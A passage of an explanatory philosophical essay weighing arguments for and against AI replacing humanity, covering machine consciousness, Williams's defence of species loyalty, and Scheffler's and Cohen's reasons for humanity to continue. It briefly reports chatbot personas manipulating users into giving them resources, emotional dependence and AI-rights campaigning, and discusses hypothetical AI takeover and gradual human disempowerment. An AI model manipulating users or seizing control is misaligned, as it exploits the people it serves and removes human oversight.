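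| Attention schema | The system has a simplified model of its own attention | Could be conscious, with the right design |
| Integrated information | The physical parts affect each other as a unified whole | Hardly conscious at all, whatever program it runs |
| Biological views | Processes that only living bodies have | Not conscious |

If engineers copied a human brain neuron by neuron in software, the copy might fall in love and write poems about it. On the first three theories, it would probably be conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory would say that it felt almost nothing, because they think consciousness depends on how the chips are wired, not on what they compute. They could accept that a machine with different hardware was conscious, but an AI company has no commercial reason to choose chips that would make its machines conscious.

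Experiments haven't settled which theory is right. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test that supporters of the global workspace and integrated information theories had helped to design. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, and the results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Such work can eliminate theories, but it relies on people who can say what they saw and whose consciousness nobody doubts.

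A chatbot's own reports are poor evidence of whether it is conscious, because it has learned to talk from people who have feelings. When Anthropic questioned its model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model's answers put the chance that it was conscious at 15 to 20 percent. A system with no inner life, trained on the same text, might produce the same figure. Some experiments check a model's reports against its internal states. In 2025 Anthropic researchers inserted the internal pattern for a particular concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models identified the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that they have some access to their own states, which matters on a higher-order theory of consciousness, but it can't show that having those states feels like anything.

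Elamrani judges that current systems are most likely not conscious in the human sense, though some metaphysical views allow that they could be. At a workshop in 2001, leading researchers agreed that computers or robots could in principle be conscious one day. A quarter-century later, the field has many more theories and implementations but no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious.

This uncertainty counts against replacement because, as Shiller warned, people may take machines to be conscious when they aren't. If the best evidence gave a proposed successor a 60 percent chance of being conscious, replacing ourselves with it would carry a 40 percent risk of replacing conscious beings with something that isn't conscious. If it lived alongside us, there would at least still be conscious beings. Faggella's own image also supports coexistence, because lighting a second torch doesn't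 put out the first. Thomas Jefferson used a similar image for ideas in 1813, when he wrote that someone who lights his candle from another person's gets light without leaving that person in the dark.

The image of a flame passing from torch to torch is also misleading because a person's consciousness doesn't pass to anyone else when they die. Consciousness exists only in particular beings, and if all humans died, nothing they had felt would continue in the machines.

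### Who could recognise higher goods

Suppose the successor were certainly conscious. Faggella would still want it to reach higher goods, and someone would have to tell whether it had.

John Stuart Mill faced a smaller version of this problem in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he claimed that some pleasures are better in kind than others. His test was to ask people who had experienced both. Nobody has been a horseshoe crab, so Mill's test can't support even our confidence that music is better than whatever a crab enjoys. With a superintelligence, the only judge who had experienced both kinds of life might be the superintelligence itself, which would be ruling on the value of its own.

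It might tell us that its experiences were better than ours, and we might believe it. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He points out that some personas of ChatGPT-4o have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, though few people would want that chatbot to run the future. A more persuasive AI could convince us without having found any higher goods.

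Checking in small steps would be safer. A seven-year-old can't see the point of a love story, but at seventeen she can, and can explain part of it to her younger brother. If people improved their own minds gradually, those a little ahead could report back to those behind. Kulveit thinks biological humans could become much smarter and wiser, and that we should try that first. The subtitle of Faggella's interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes AI that "evolves our values without replacing them", which might allow a similar check. The reports wouldn't always be reliable, though, since people who take up heroin also say that others are missing out.

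Even if we could confirm that a machine had higher goods, that wouldn't show it had a stronger claim to exist. Hospital staff don't allocate beds according to which patients appreciate Bach more. To rank claims to exist, Faggella also needs the premise that beings with higher goods matter more. He seems to accept it, since Kulveit quotes him describing a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents".

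Eric Schwitzgebel takes this possibility seriously in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. He suggests that most people treat moral standing as having a maximum, which every human reaches. But a being could perhaps have much more of whatever gives it moral standing, which for a classical utilitarian is the capacity for pleasure and suffering. Such a being might deserve priority over us, as a human life deserves priority over a frog's.

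Having priority over others in a conflict still doesn't give a being the right to replace them. If you can save only a child or a frog from a fire, you should save the child, but you shouldn't drain every pond to make room for more children. Faggella would also have to show that humans prevent the higher goods from being realized. He might argue, as Shiller does, that we use up resources that better-off minds need. But that argument would work just as well for larger amounts of ordinary goods, so it doesn't depend on the goods being higher.

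Horseshoe crabs are an awkward example for Faggella because they didn't have to die out for Mozart to compose, and they still exist. Humans do harm them, though. Companies on the American coast take blood from hundreds of thousands of the crabs a year to test injectable drugs for bacterial contamination, and some of the crabs die. A crab that could understand Faggella's argument might be glad that music exists and still want a say in what succeeded it.

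### No fixed human form

Samuel objects to the successionists' assumptions that AI is our rightful heir because it is the next step in cosmic evolution, and that it would be wrong to hold back a moral superior. She thinks both rest on the idea that value comes from some cosmic vantage point. She replies that value is always value *to* someone, "and we're valuable to us."

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the universe wants something from us, but it doesn't exclude machines. If an AI were conscious, its life could be valuable to it in the same sense. The answer also doesn't refute someone who thinks that all these lives count impersonally and that we should add them up. Samuel needs a reason for humans to give special weight to what is valuable to humans.

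Faggella has a different reply. He says humanity won't last in its present form anyway, and we can either let chance decide what follows or try to make it something good. Samuel agrees that our present form won't last, pointing out that an agricultural diet reshaped our jaws and that algorithms are now reshaping our attention. She is therefore dissatisfied with humanists who defend a fixed list of human traits. She cites Pope Leo, whose encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* calls it a pressing duty "to remain profoundly human". She says this kind of response allows technology to cure diseases but not to augment the species.

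The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Samuel quotes, rejects succession without relying on the older view, which she calls "the naive version of humanism". In *The AI Mirror* (2024) she borrows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that humans have no finished nature and must continually make themselves. She argues that AI systems trained on our records reflect what people have already said and done, so they can't decide for us what to become. This is a stronger objection to today's chatbots than to the machines Sutton hopes for, which would learn from their own experience.

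Still, Vallor's view shows what is wrong with Faggella's inference. English has changed so much since *Beowulf* that few speakers can now read the poem. Trying to freeze the language in the year 1000 would have been silly, but that was no reason to abolish it. Similarly, our descendants will differ from us, but that doesn't mean we might as well have none. Forethought's guest essayist, Bentham's Bulldog, argues that human values will also shift dramatically over long periods, so alien values aren't a special drawback of letting AIs pursue the good. He is right that a human future offers no guarantee against alien values. But when change happens over many generations, people can take part in it and object to it along the way.

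A humanist who gives up the fixed list needs another way to judge which changes are losses. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes a "Shakespeare test", which a future civilization passes if it could still appreciate Shakespeare. He thinks it would be a horror if parents, lovers and enemies had changed so much that the plays no longer applied to them.

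The test handles ordinary cultural difference fairly well. When the anthropologist Laura Bohannan told the story of *Hamlet* to Tiv elders in Nigeria, they thought Claudius had done well to marry his brother's widow so quickly, but they still had much to say about the family. The test is less useful for machines. A chatbot can already discuss *Hamlet* at length, so whether it passes depends on whether appreciation requires feeling, which returns us to the problem of consciousness.

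Samuel's alternative is a plural humanism, in which there is no single approved form of human being. A woman with a brain implant and her brother who refuses one could both belong to humanity's future. This answers Faggella better than the fixed list does, because it lets people welcome change without choosing a successor for everyone. It is harder to apply when one person's choice limits another's. If every employer came to expect the implant, the brother would have to give up his career to refuse it.

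### Why the view spreads

Kulveit argues that ideas like these appeal to AI developers because they ease the discomfort of holding conflicting feelings and beliefs. He says developers want to be heroes despite the dangers they know about, and grieve at becoming obsolete. They also don't want to end up on the wrong side of history, and they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Ideas that relieve this discomfort have an advantage whether or not they are true.

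Successionism is an ideal remedy because it lets AI developers believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Kulveit thinks people assemble it from ideas already in circulation, such as contempt for humans as apes, the language of movements against racism, and the thought that machines are our children. He expects chatbots to help, because users preserve the personas that claim to be conscious and win their protection. But he regards successionism as one of the less common remedies. More developers tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to build powerful AI first.

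This is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations rather than measurements. He predicts that the pressure is greatest on those closest to building advanced AI, which fits the researcher on the balcony. It fits Faggella, who runs a market research firm, and Shiller, a philosopher, less well. Some people may also work on AI because they already held such views. Yudkowsky decided as a teenager that creating a superintelligence was the most important thing he could do, and then went to work on it.

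As with Geraci's reading of de Garis, none of this shows that the belief is false. Suppose a surgeon believes in her operation because she couldn't bear to think she had harmed hundreds of patients. The operation might still work, and we could find out by comparing her patients with others, but her confidence isn't much evidence that it does. In the same way, if Kulveit is right, the number of AI developers who favour succession is little evidence of whether they are correct. He advises people to pause when an argument makes them the hero, which is a good reason to check the argument again.

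Humanists should check theirs too. Anyone whose children might be replaced has a strong motive to believe that replacing them would be wrong.

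## Loyalty to our own species: Williams's "The Human Prejudice"

Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" at a birthday party for Musk in the Napa Valley. The two were arguing about whether digital minds should be free to take over from humans, and Page said Musk was treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon. The story comes from Musk and his guests. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the party to 2013, while the New York Times dates it to 2015. Page doesn't seem to have given his own version in public, so he may have put it more carefully.

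The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Both were defending animals. When someone applies the charge to machines, it amounts to this argument:

1. It is wrong to count a being's interests for less because of a trait that doesn't matter morally.
2. What a being is made of, and which species it belongs to, don't matter morally.
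3. Therefore, it is wrong to count a digital mind's interests for less because it isn't human.

Even if the argument is sound, it supports less than Page wanted. Someone can count a conscious machine's interests equally without letting it take over, just as people who reject racism don't conclude that one race should make way for another. Musk could accept all three statements and still oppose Page if he feared that the machines would feel nothing or would kill people.

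### Importance without the universe

Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), published three years after the English philosopher's death, disputes the second premise. A University of Oregon notice of an earlier lecture, also titled *The Human Prejudice*, quotes his view that people who condemn our preference for humans are trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

Renaissance thinkers disagreed about whether humans were splendid or wretched, but nearly all believed that the universe, or God, took a special interest in us. Williams thinks this belief is dying, but that a gloomier version survives, in which humans rank very near the bottom of a cosmic scale. He finds it in Bertrand Russell's writing about the vast and pitiless universe. Williams says this is a mistake, because there is no such scale for humans to rank low on. De Garis seems to make the same mistake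 when he says that humans are nothing on the cosmic scale.

Humans can be important from our point of view even if the universe has none. Williams says that people who give humans priority need only believe that humans "are more important to us", not that humans are more important in absolute terms. In the same way, a woman who goes to her father's funeral and not to a stranger's isn't claiming that her father was the greater man.

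Critics reply that a preference without a reason is just a prejudice. Singer proposes that we look instead at whether a being is a person, roughly one that is self-aware and can reason. Williams asks why those properties should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we care about them, being human should count too, since we also care about that. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, we are back to imagining that our best features are "being cheered on by the universe".

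Williams's argument doesn't quite refute Singer. Teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, point out that someone who denies that humans matter more is also judging from a human point of view. Singer can say that suffering is bad whoever feels it without claiming to judge from the point of view of the universe. So Williams has shown that people can be loyal to their species without believing that humans have cosmic importance, but he still has to show that this loyalty is good.

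### The benevolent aliens

Williams thinks we rarely notice this loyalty because no other creature on Earth can argue with us about it, so he imagines aliens who can. If they came to destroy us, we would defend ourselves, and he finds that case easy. He is more interested in aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our customs.

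People would divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters would campaign under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams says the slogan would be an ethical appeal, like a Basque separatist's call for loyalty to the Basques. He thinks we already rely on loyalty to our species whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human.

Williams next imagines that the aliens study our history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until someone removes us. People who want morality to rise above every local attachment might have to agree. If they hesitated, Williams doesn't see how they could be sure that their hesitation wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

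But many people would side with the humans without any special loyalty to them. If removing us means killing us, a visitor from a third planet could object that the aliens have no right to kill innocent people for the good of the galaxy. And if humans planned to wipe out a harmless alien species for the same reason, a decent human would side with the aliens. Loyalty matters more when nobody's rights are at stake. Suppose the aliens merely ask us to stop having children, promise everyone a comfortable old age, and offer to put the Earth to better use afterwards. We might refuse because we want there to be more people like us, and Williams would say we need no further reason.

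Guillaume Verdon has offered a different reason for changing sides. In an interview that Truthdig quotes, he says people instinctively favour their family, tribe and nation, and then "team human", but that if you care only about your team, there is no guarantee that you will always win. That is true, but it isn't a reason to stop caring about your team. People who support a bad cricket team keep supporting it even though they know it will probably lose.

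### Singer's and Savulescu's replies

Singer answered Williams in 2009. In a passage that Grau quotes in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Singer says we should reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could decide that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if it were the only way, he thinks we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept the verdict.

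Singer is correct that loyalty to a group can't justify everything the group does. But his answer favours the aliens only if the right act is whichever has the best results. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can join the resisters and also be on the side that does what is right.

The two men also disagreed about impartiality. Many utilitarians ask what an ideal observer who knew everything and cared about everyone equally would want. Williams says that anyone who really took on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Julian Savulescu both object that the observer would take in the world's happiness too. Grau, who defends Williams, doubts that any amount of joy would console someone in that much torment. He may be right about how the observer would feel, but that doesn't discredit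 the standard of equal concern. A surgeon who felt every patient's pain couldn't operate, but she can give each patient's pain equal weight without feeling it when she draws up her waiting list.

Savulescu's reply, a 2009 chapter subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", is about how we should treat beings far more capable than ourselves. He argues that being human is just a matter of chromosomes, or of which creatures one can breed with, so it is as arbitrary as race. He thinks we wouldn't much mind discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon, which suggests that we never cared about species in the first place. He defends what Williams calls personism, the view that being a person is what matters. In Savulescu's version, moral status rises with a person's capacities, and he concludes that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human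 line".

According to Grau, Savulescu accepts that this version of personism gives smarter people more of a right to live. But people condemn racism largely because they think all humans have equal moral status, and ranking humans by ability conflicts with that belief. Savulescu could avoid this conflict by saying that every person has the same status, but then superior beings wouldn't outrank us either.

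Grau replies to the example of the silicon neighbours that Williams meant "species" in the everyday sense of the kind of beings we are, not in the biologist's sense. People had this everyday idea long before anyone knew about chromosomes. The neighbours would still be human in this sense, since we have grown up with them, married them and buried them. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) had also defended Williams against Savulescu.

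Grau's reply makes Williams's view more plausible but less useful against Page. If silicon neighbours can be one of us, then being made of silicon doesn't by itself exclude digital minds. Robots that lived among people for generations might come to belong in the same way. A defender of humanity could welcome them on those terms and still refuse to let newly built machines replace everyone.

### What is wrong with loyalty to a race

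A defender of species loyalty still has to explain why it is better than loyalty to a race. Williams observes that racists have rarely thought "he's black" was enough reason to treat someone badly. When they had to justify themselves, they said that other races are stupid or immoral, which is false and self-serving. People who favour humans don't usually rely on a further reason like this.

Savulescu answers that racists could also favour their own race without claiming that it is superior. A landlord might say that black people are as clever and honest as white people, but that he would rather let his flats to whites. He would still be a racist, even though he had said nothing false about anyone. Williams himself admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice, despite the difference he describes.

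Williams also points out that animals can't question how we treat them, so the only question is how we should treat them. But a white man who asks only how "we" should treat people of other races is already prejudiced. If a machine had interests and could argue for them, it would be in the position of the people he ignores. Williams expects that if intelligent aliens arrive, how we should treat them will no longer be the only question either.

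A better explanation is that the landlord denies people a home they should be able to rent on the same terms as anyone else, and he does it for the sake of a tie that isn't worth much. Sharing a skin colour with a stranger gives you almost nothing in common. A man who spends his savings on keeping the Basque language alive also favours his own group, but a shared language is worth caring about, and he hasn't taken anything from people who speak Spanish.

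Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, suggest that partiality is reasonable when it rests on a relationship that is valuable for its own sake. They propose that humans have such a relationship because we share the history in which our species developed reason, culture and the other abilities that make us persons. An appeal to shared history does not justify partiality among white people in the same way, because the histories worth caring about belong to particular villages, churches and countries, which people of any colour can join.

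White nationalists also claim that their people face replacement, but immigration differs from replacement by machines. Suppose immigrants settle in a mostly white town and, over two centuries, everyone intermarries. People there now look different, but the old families have descendants, and the town still has its school and its football club. If machines replaced humanity, every family would end, whatever its colour. Williams notes that humans and aliens couldn't merge by having children together, as human groups can. Loyalty to humanity can therefore protect something that all humans share, without requiring anyone to think less of another human being.

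Loyalty to our species is still a kind of group loyalty, and like the others it can go wrong when people use it to excuse cruelty to outsiders. Williams grants that critics of speciesism often have a point about how we treat animals. He also says that many people distrust group loyalty in the powerful but respect it, up to a point, in the weak. Humans are powerful compared with animals and with any AI they can switch off, but they would be weak compared with a superintelligence. So loyalty to our species could be a respectable reason to resist a superintelligence that tried to take over the Earth, even if it would be a poor excuse for mistreating a conscious chatbot.

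### Favouring humans without wronging anyone

People can be allowed to favour their own side without being allowed to wrong others. A father may pay for his own daughter's piano lessons and not for the neighbours' daughter's, but he may not steal from the neighbours to do so.

Pugh and his co-authors test how far such a permission extends by adapting an example from Williams. He says that when we hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, we rush to save them without needing to know anything else. In their version, a kindly alien, who is a person in every relevant sense, is in one room and a permanently unconscious human is in another. If you can save only one, they think you must save the alien. But if the human is a person too, they think you may plausibly choose the human. They conclude that being a person matters far more than being human, and that we may favour humans only after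 we have met our duties to other persons. This is a notable concession from Savulescu, one of the co-authors, though they make it tentatively and warn that it may turn out to be speciesism.

Grau borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A corpse isn't a person and can't suffer, yet most people think it matters that the body is human. This suggests that we treat being human as more than a moral tiebreaker between persons, though it doesn't show that a corpse should ever come before a living alien.

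Even a weak partiality might be enough to reject replacement, depending on when the choice comes. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Pugh and colleagues cite, thinks that membership of our species could justify doing only "marginally more" for humans than for others. In the invented figures used earlier to test Shiller's argument, an all-human world had a total welfare of 600 billion and an all-artificial one 2,700 billion. If partiality simply meant multiplying human welfare by some factor, that factor would have to exceed 4.5 for the human world to come out ahead, which is far more than marginal.

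But that calculation treats beings who may never exist as if they already needed our help, like the alien in the fire. Shiller's argument implies a strong duty to create happy beings. Unless there is such a duty, people may decline to build their replacements because they would rather have grandchildren. Once the machines existed and were conscious, that preference would not justify deleting them to make room for the grandchildren, any more than it would justify killing the neighbours.

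The permission to favor one's own kind would also apply to conscious AIs. They would be allowed to save one another from a fire before saving us, but they would have no more right than we would to start the fire.

### Goals that need no defence

The LessWrong essay *Alignment and succession* goes further than Williams and says that people may have goals without justifying them in objective terms. Its author imagines a "forest successionist" who offers to replace a wood with plastic plants and drones. Whatever you say you like about the wood, such as its greenness or its birds, the successionist promises more of it, and he calls you backward for preferring real trees. The author thinks you can turn him down without first producing a theory of what makes forests good. The essay recommends a certain "territoriality", in which people defend their slice of the universe even if someone claims to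 have proved that something else would use it better.

This is sensible advice for anyone who feels obliged to give in whenever they lose an argument. A widow doesn't need a theory of value to keep wearing her wedding ring. But one reader of the essay objected that the founders and employees of AI companies could use the same reasoning to say they needn't justify their desire to build superintelligence to anyone. The AI could then claim the whole universe on the same grounds.

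The author could answer that each of us is entitled only to our own slice, and that a company building something that might displace everyone is interfering with other people's slices. This answer covers an AI that seizes power, but not the case the reader already had in mind, in which people gradually lose control without anyone violating their property rights. Suppose every employer replaces its staff with cheaper AIs, and every landowner sells to the highest bidder, usually a company that AIs run. Nobody has interfered with anyone else's slice, but after fifty years most people own very little and have even less say in what happens.

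To prevent this, people would need rules about what companies and landowners may do, and they would have to justify those rules to the people they restrict. Wanting the rules wouldn't be enough, just as the landlord who prefers white tenants owes the people he turns away a better reason than his preference. So a right to pursue goals without explaining them is plausible for what we do with our own lives, but it can't settle how people who want different things should share a world.

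Another reader of the essay doesn't feel the loyalty Williams describes. He says he is no more attached to a human civilization 10,000 years from now than to one of posthuman AIs. When someone asked whether he would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot, he said he didn't plan to have children and would rather spend his time on other things, including robots. Williams says humans are more important "to us", but this reader doesn't include himself in that "us", so asking him which side he is on won't do much to persuade him.

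### Worth that doesn't depend on us

Williams described belief in the absolute importance of humans as "firmly dead or at least well on the way out", but Pope Leo XIV still holds it. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of workers in the industrial age.

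*Magnifica Humanitas* bases human worth on what humans are, whereas Williams bases our special concern for humans on our belonging to the same species. In Catholic teaching, God made human beings in his own image, so each of them has a dignity that doesn't depend on intelligence, usefulness or anyone's affection. Loyalty to the human species gives a superintelligence no reason to spare us, since it isn't one of us. But if the Catholic teaching is true, a superintelligence must still respect human lives, and so must an alien or a reader who feels no loyalty to humanity.

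If people have dignity, some arguments for replacing them also fail. Immanuel Kant, who based dignity on reason and not on God's image, said that a thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, whereas a thing with dignity has no equivalent. On this view, it is a mistake to ask how many happy machines would make up for the loss of a person. Showing that the machines were cleverer wouldn't justify the replacement either. Thomas Aquinas thought that angels had far greater intellects than ours, yet he didn't conclude that they should replace us.

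The religious version won't persuade people who don't believe in God, and Williams would say that it assumes a picture of the universe he thinks we have outgrown. Kant's version needs no theology, but it may protect machines too, because a machine that could reason about how to act might have the same dignity as a human. It would then be wrong for people to enslave such machines, and for the machines to kill people.

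Both versions protect individuals better than they protect the species. If the last generation freely chose to have no children and lived out their lives in comfort, nobody would have killed them or used them as a mere means. Anyone who thinks this would still be a terrible loss needs a further reason why humanity should continue.

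## Why humanity should continue: Scheffler, Cohen and Frick

The philosophers Samuel Scheffler, G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick each give a reason for humanity to continue that doesn't require humans to be the best possible beings. Scheffler argues that people now alive depend on those who will come later. Cohen thinks we have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with better ones. Frick argues that humanity as a whole has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake.

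These arguments are easy to use against a universe of paperclips and harder to use against a successor that resembles us. Suppose people stop having children, everyone now alive grows old in comfort, and conscious machines then take over. If the machines speak our languages, carry on our research, remember us by name and live somewhat better lives than we do, it isn't obvious what the world would lose.

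### The doomsday and infertility cases

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives other people go on living after you die. He asks you to imagine knowing that you will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy all human life thirty days after your death. Although the asteroid wouldn't shorten your life or cause you pain, Scheffler expects most people would be devastated and would lose interest in much of what they now do. For example, a scientist working towards a cancer cure that was fifty years away would have little reason to continue.

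The asteroid would also kill your children and friends, so perhaps you would be upset only about them. Scheffler therefore adds a second case, like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everybody becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but he still expects widespread despair. We already know that almost everyone now alive will be dead in a century, and we get on with our lives. So our despair in the infertile world would come from the absence of strangers who don't exist yet. In a passage from Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler says that in one specific sense our own survival matters less to us than humanity's, because humanity's imminent end would do more than our own to stop us caring about other things.

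You want people to live on after you, whether or not you ever find out that they do. Scheffler points out that if someone offered you a pill that would make you wrongly believe they will, you wouldn't think that taking it would restore the value of your life.

If Scheffler is right, even a peaceful extinction would greatly harm the living, and Shiller's condition that the harm be comparatively small would be hard to meet. But Scheffler is only predicting how people would react. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the bigger difference was between the last two. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, nearly half did. Many people therefore don't at first find the loss of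 future generations especially terrible, though answering a questionnaire is very different from living in a world without children.

Mark Johnston raised a different objection, that Scheffler's view makes life look like a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's profit comes from the next investor's money. If our lives get their value from the next generation's lives, and theirs from the generation after, then the last generation's lives have no value, and so neither do any of the lives before them.

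But this follows only if lives have no value of their own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each life has 60 units of value by itself and gains 40 percent of the value of a life in the next generation.

| Generations still to come | Value of a life now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 84 |
| 2 | 93.6 |
| 3 | 97.4 |
| 5 | 99.6 |

If the generations went on forever, each life would be worth 100. Lives in the last generation are worth far less than that, but lives five generations earlier lose less than half a percent. This fits how we react to the distant end of the world. Audiences laugh when a boy in *Annie Hall*, a film Scheffler discusses, stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart.

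### Why care about future generations

These cases show what people depend on, but not what they have reason to protect. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler describes four kinds of reason for wanting human generations to continue:

- **Interest:** our own lives go better if we can expect others to follow.
- **Love:** many of us love humanity, and so would hate to see it end.
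- **Valuation:** someone who values jazz wants it to last, and it can last only if future people play it and listen to it.
- **Reciprocity:** future people depend on us for a habitable planet, but we also depend on them for much of the point of what we do.

None of these tells us to have as many descendants as possible.

The machine heirs would satisfy some of these reasons, since they could prove a dead mathematician's conjecture and keep playing jazz. But people who love something usually won't accept a substitute for it. A man whose wife is dying won't be consoled to hear that a woman who knows all her stories will move in afterwards.

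According to Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Scheffler thinks valuing something involves being attached to it, and that we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with. Nobody is acquainted with machines that don't exist yet, so nobody can value them now as many people value humanity. We can therefore have a reason to keep humanity even if we would have valued the machines just as much.

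This reason doesn't necessarily apply to everyone, because Scheffler doesn't think that people must all care about every valuable thing. The reader who felt no more attached to a distant human civilization than to a civilization of AIs may not have this reason.

### Danaher's artificial offspring

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher turns Scheffler's argument into a case for building robots by widening the afterlife to include any "human-like beings" who live on after us. He says the infertility case shows that we don't need to be related to future people, since we would miss strangers too. He concludes that what matters is that their lives are roughly like ours, with similar values and projects, and that robots could have such lives.

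Danaher thinks robots might continue our projects better than our children could. They could be tireless, less prone to distraction and free of disease. They could travel between the stars without air or water, and so outlive the Earth. Nobody would have to go through pregnancy to create them. He tests whether they would satisfy us by rerunning the doomsday case with a next generation made up only of robots, like the android Data in *Star Trek*. He thinks that if you learned a catastrophe would wipe them out thirty days after your death, you would despair just as much as in the original case.

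You might well be upset, but that doesn't show the robots would have been enough. Many people would be very upset to learn that every elephant would die thirty days after their own death, but they wouldn't accept elephants as humanity's only heirs. A better test would be to tell people in the infertile world that robots were coming and see how much of their despair remained.

The infertility case also can't show that being human doesn't matter, because the strangers missing from it are all human. It shows that the missing people needn't be your relatives. Robots would also carry on some projects better than others. Danaher himself uses work on a cancer cure as an example of a project that would lose its meaning if nobody were left to need it, but robots that can't get cancer wouldn't need a cure either.

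Danaher also requires too little evidence to treat a robot as conscious. He says we can only infer that other humans are conscious from how they behave, so we should judge robots the same way. But we also know that other people have brains like ours, whereas a robot's speech, like a chatbot's, may only imitate the people it learned from.

Danaher's conclusion is more modest than his title suggests. He would be happy for people to keep having children while they build robots. In a footnote he adds that the robots' abilities should be within the human range or slightly beyond it, because beings drastically different from us might no longer care about our projects. A superintelligence wouldn't meet this condition. So even if Danaher is right about robots like Data, Scheffler's afterlife gives us no reason to want de Garis's artilects.

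### Cohen's reason to keep what exists

Cohen was a Marxist political philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, who worked on a defence of one kind of conservatism until shortly before his death in 2009. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) recommends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. His argument doesn't depend on what anyone feels. A thing can deserve this bias because of its special relation to someone, as a wedding ring does, but he is mainly interested in things that deserve it simply for being the particular valuable things they are.

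Cohen gives the example of a fine statue that we could destroy to make a slightly better one. He says that someone who did this happily would be treating the statue as a mere container for beauty, as if only the total amount of beauty mattered. We treat money this way, because swapping one ten-dollar note for another gives us nothing to regret. He thinks we shouldn't treat statues, colleges or people like that.

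The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses it as a rule: we should replace *x* with *y* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

where *x* and *y* stand for the values of the two things, and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* has because it exists. Suppose a town's statue is worth 100, its extra weight is 20, and the council can make a new one only by melting it down. A new statue worth 115 would be better, but the gain of 15 is less than 20, so the council should keep the old one. If the new statue were worth 130, the council should go ahead.

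Bader points out that Cohen's view can require us to keep something we should never have made. Suppose the council wrongly makes the statue worth 115, which then has an extra weight of 23. Replacing it with the statue worth 130 would gain only 15, so the council should now keep the one it has. Bader treats this as a problem for Cohen, but choices are often like this. A woman may have had good reasons to marry someone else, and still have no reason to leave her husband for him twenty years later. By the same rule, machines that had wrongly replaced us would deserve protection too.

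### Why this isn't status quo bias

Cohen's conservative can keep the old statue while agreeing that the new one would be finer. Her view might look like the familiar habit of preferring things as they are, but it doesn't require her to overrate what she has. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, by contrast, people seem to have valued a mug more just because they had it. Those who had just received one typically wanted about twice as much to give it up as others would pay for one.

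Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias in 2006. They would ask someone who thinks it would be bad to make people cleverer whether it would be good to make them less clever. If she rejects both changes, she needs to explain why the present level is best. A conservative about humanity would also refuse to replace us with slightly better or slightly worse beings. But she would refuse because she objects to destroying something valuable, not because she thinks we are at the best level. If machines had existed first, she would object to replacing them with us.

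Cohen's principle also covers only things that are worth keeping. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, but it wasn't valuable, so the principle gives no reason to preserve it. Cohen could therefore hold this view and remain a socialist. The principle also allows people to add new things. The town can put up a second statue in another square, and humanity can build conscious machines without dying out.

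Even so, the principle needs some exceptions. Nebel points out that nobody has a reason to preserve a pleasant sensation when a better one is available, or to make a sandcastle last forever. A successionist might compare humanity to a sandcastle, since species come and go. But part of a sandcastle's charm is that it won't last, whereas humanity doesn't seem to be any better for being likely to end soon.

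Nebel suggests that we have this kind of reason to preserve a valuable thing only if life can go well or badly for it. This explains why we shouldn't replace a person and needn't preserve a sensation. But on this view, we have such a reason to preserve humanity, and not just individual humans, only if things can go well or badly for humanity itself.

If Cohen is right, he has a good answer to the argument for machine heirs. They would preserve many existing valuable things, such as our languages and symphonies, but they would replace humanity for the sake of somewhat better lives, just as the council would replace the statue.

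Cohen's principle is less help when the gains are enormous. On the invented figures used earlier to test Shiller's argument, humanity's existence would have to count for three and a half times as much as the entire welfare of the human world to outweigh them. Cohen never claimed anything like this. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him declining to say how far his principle should give way to other principles.

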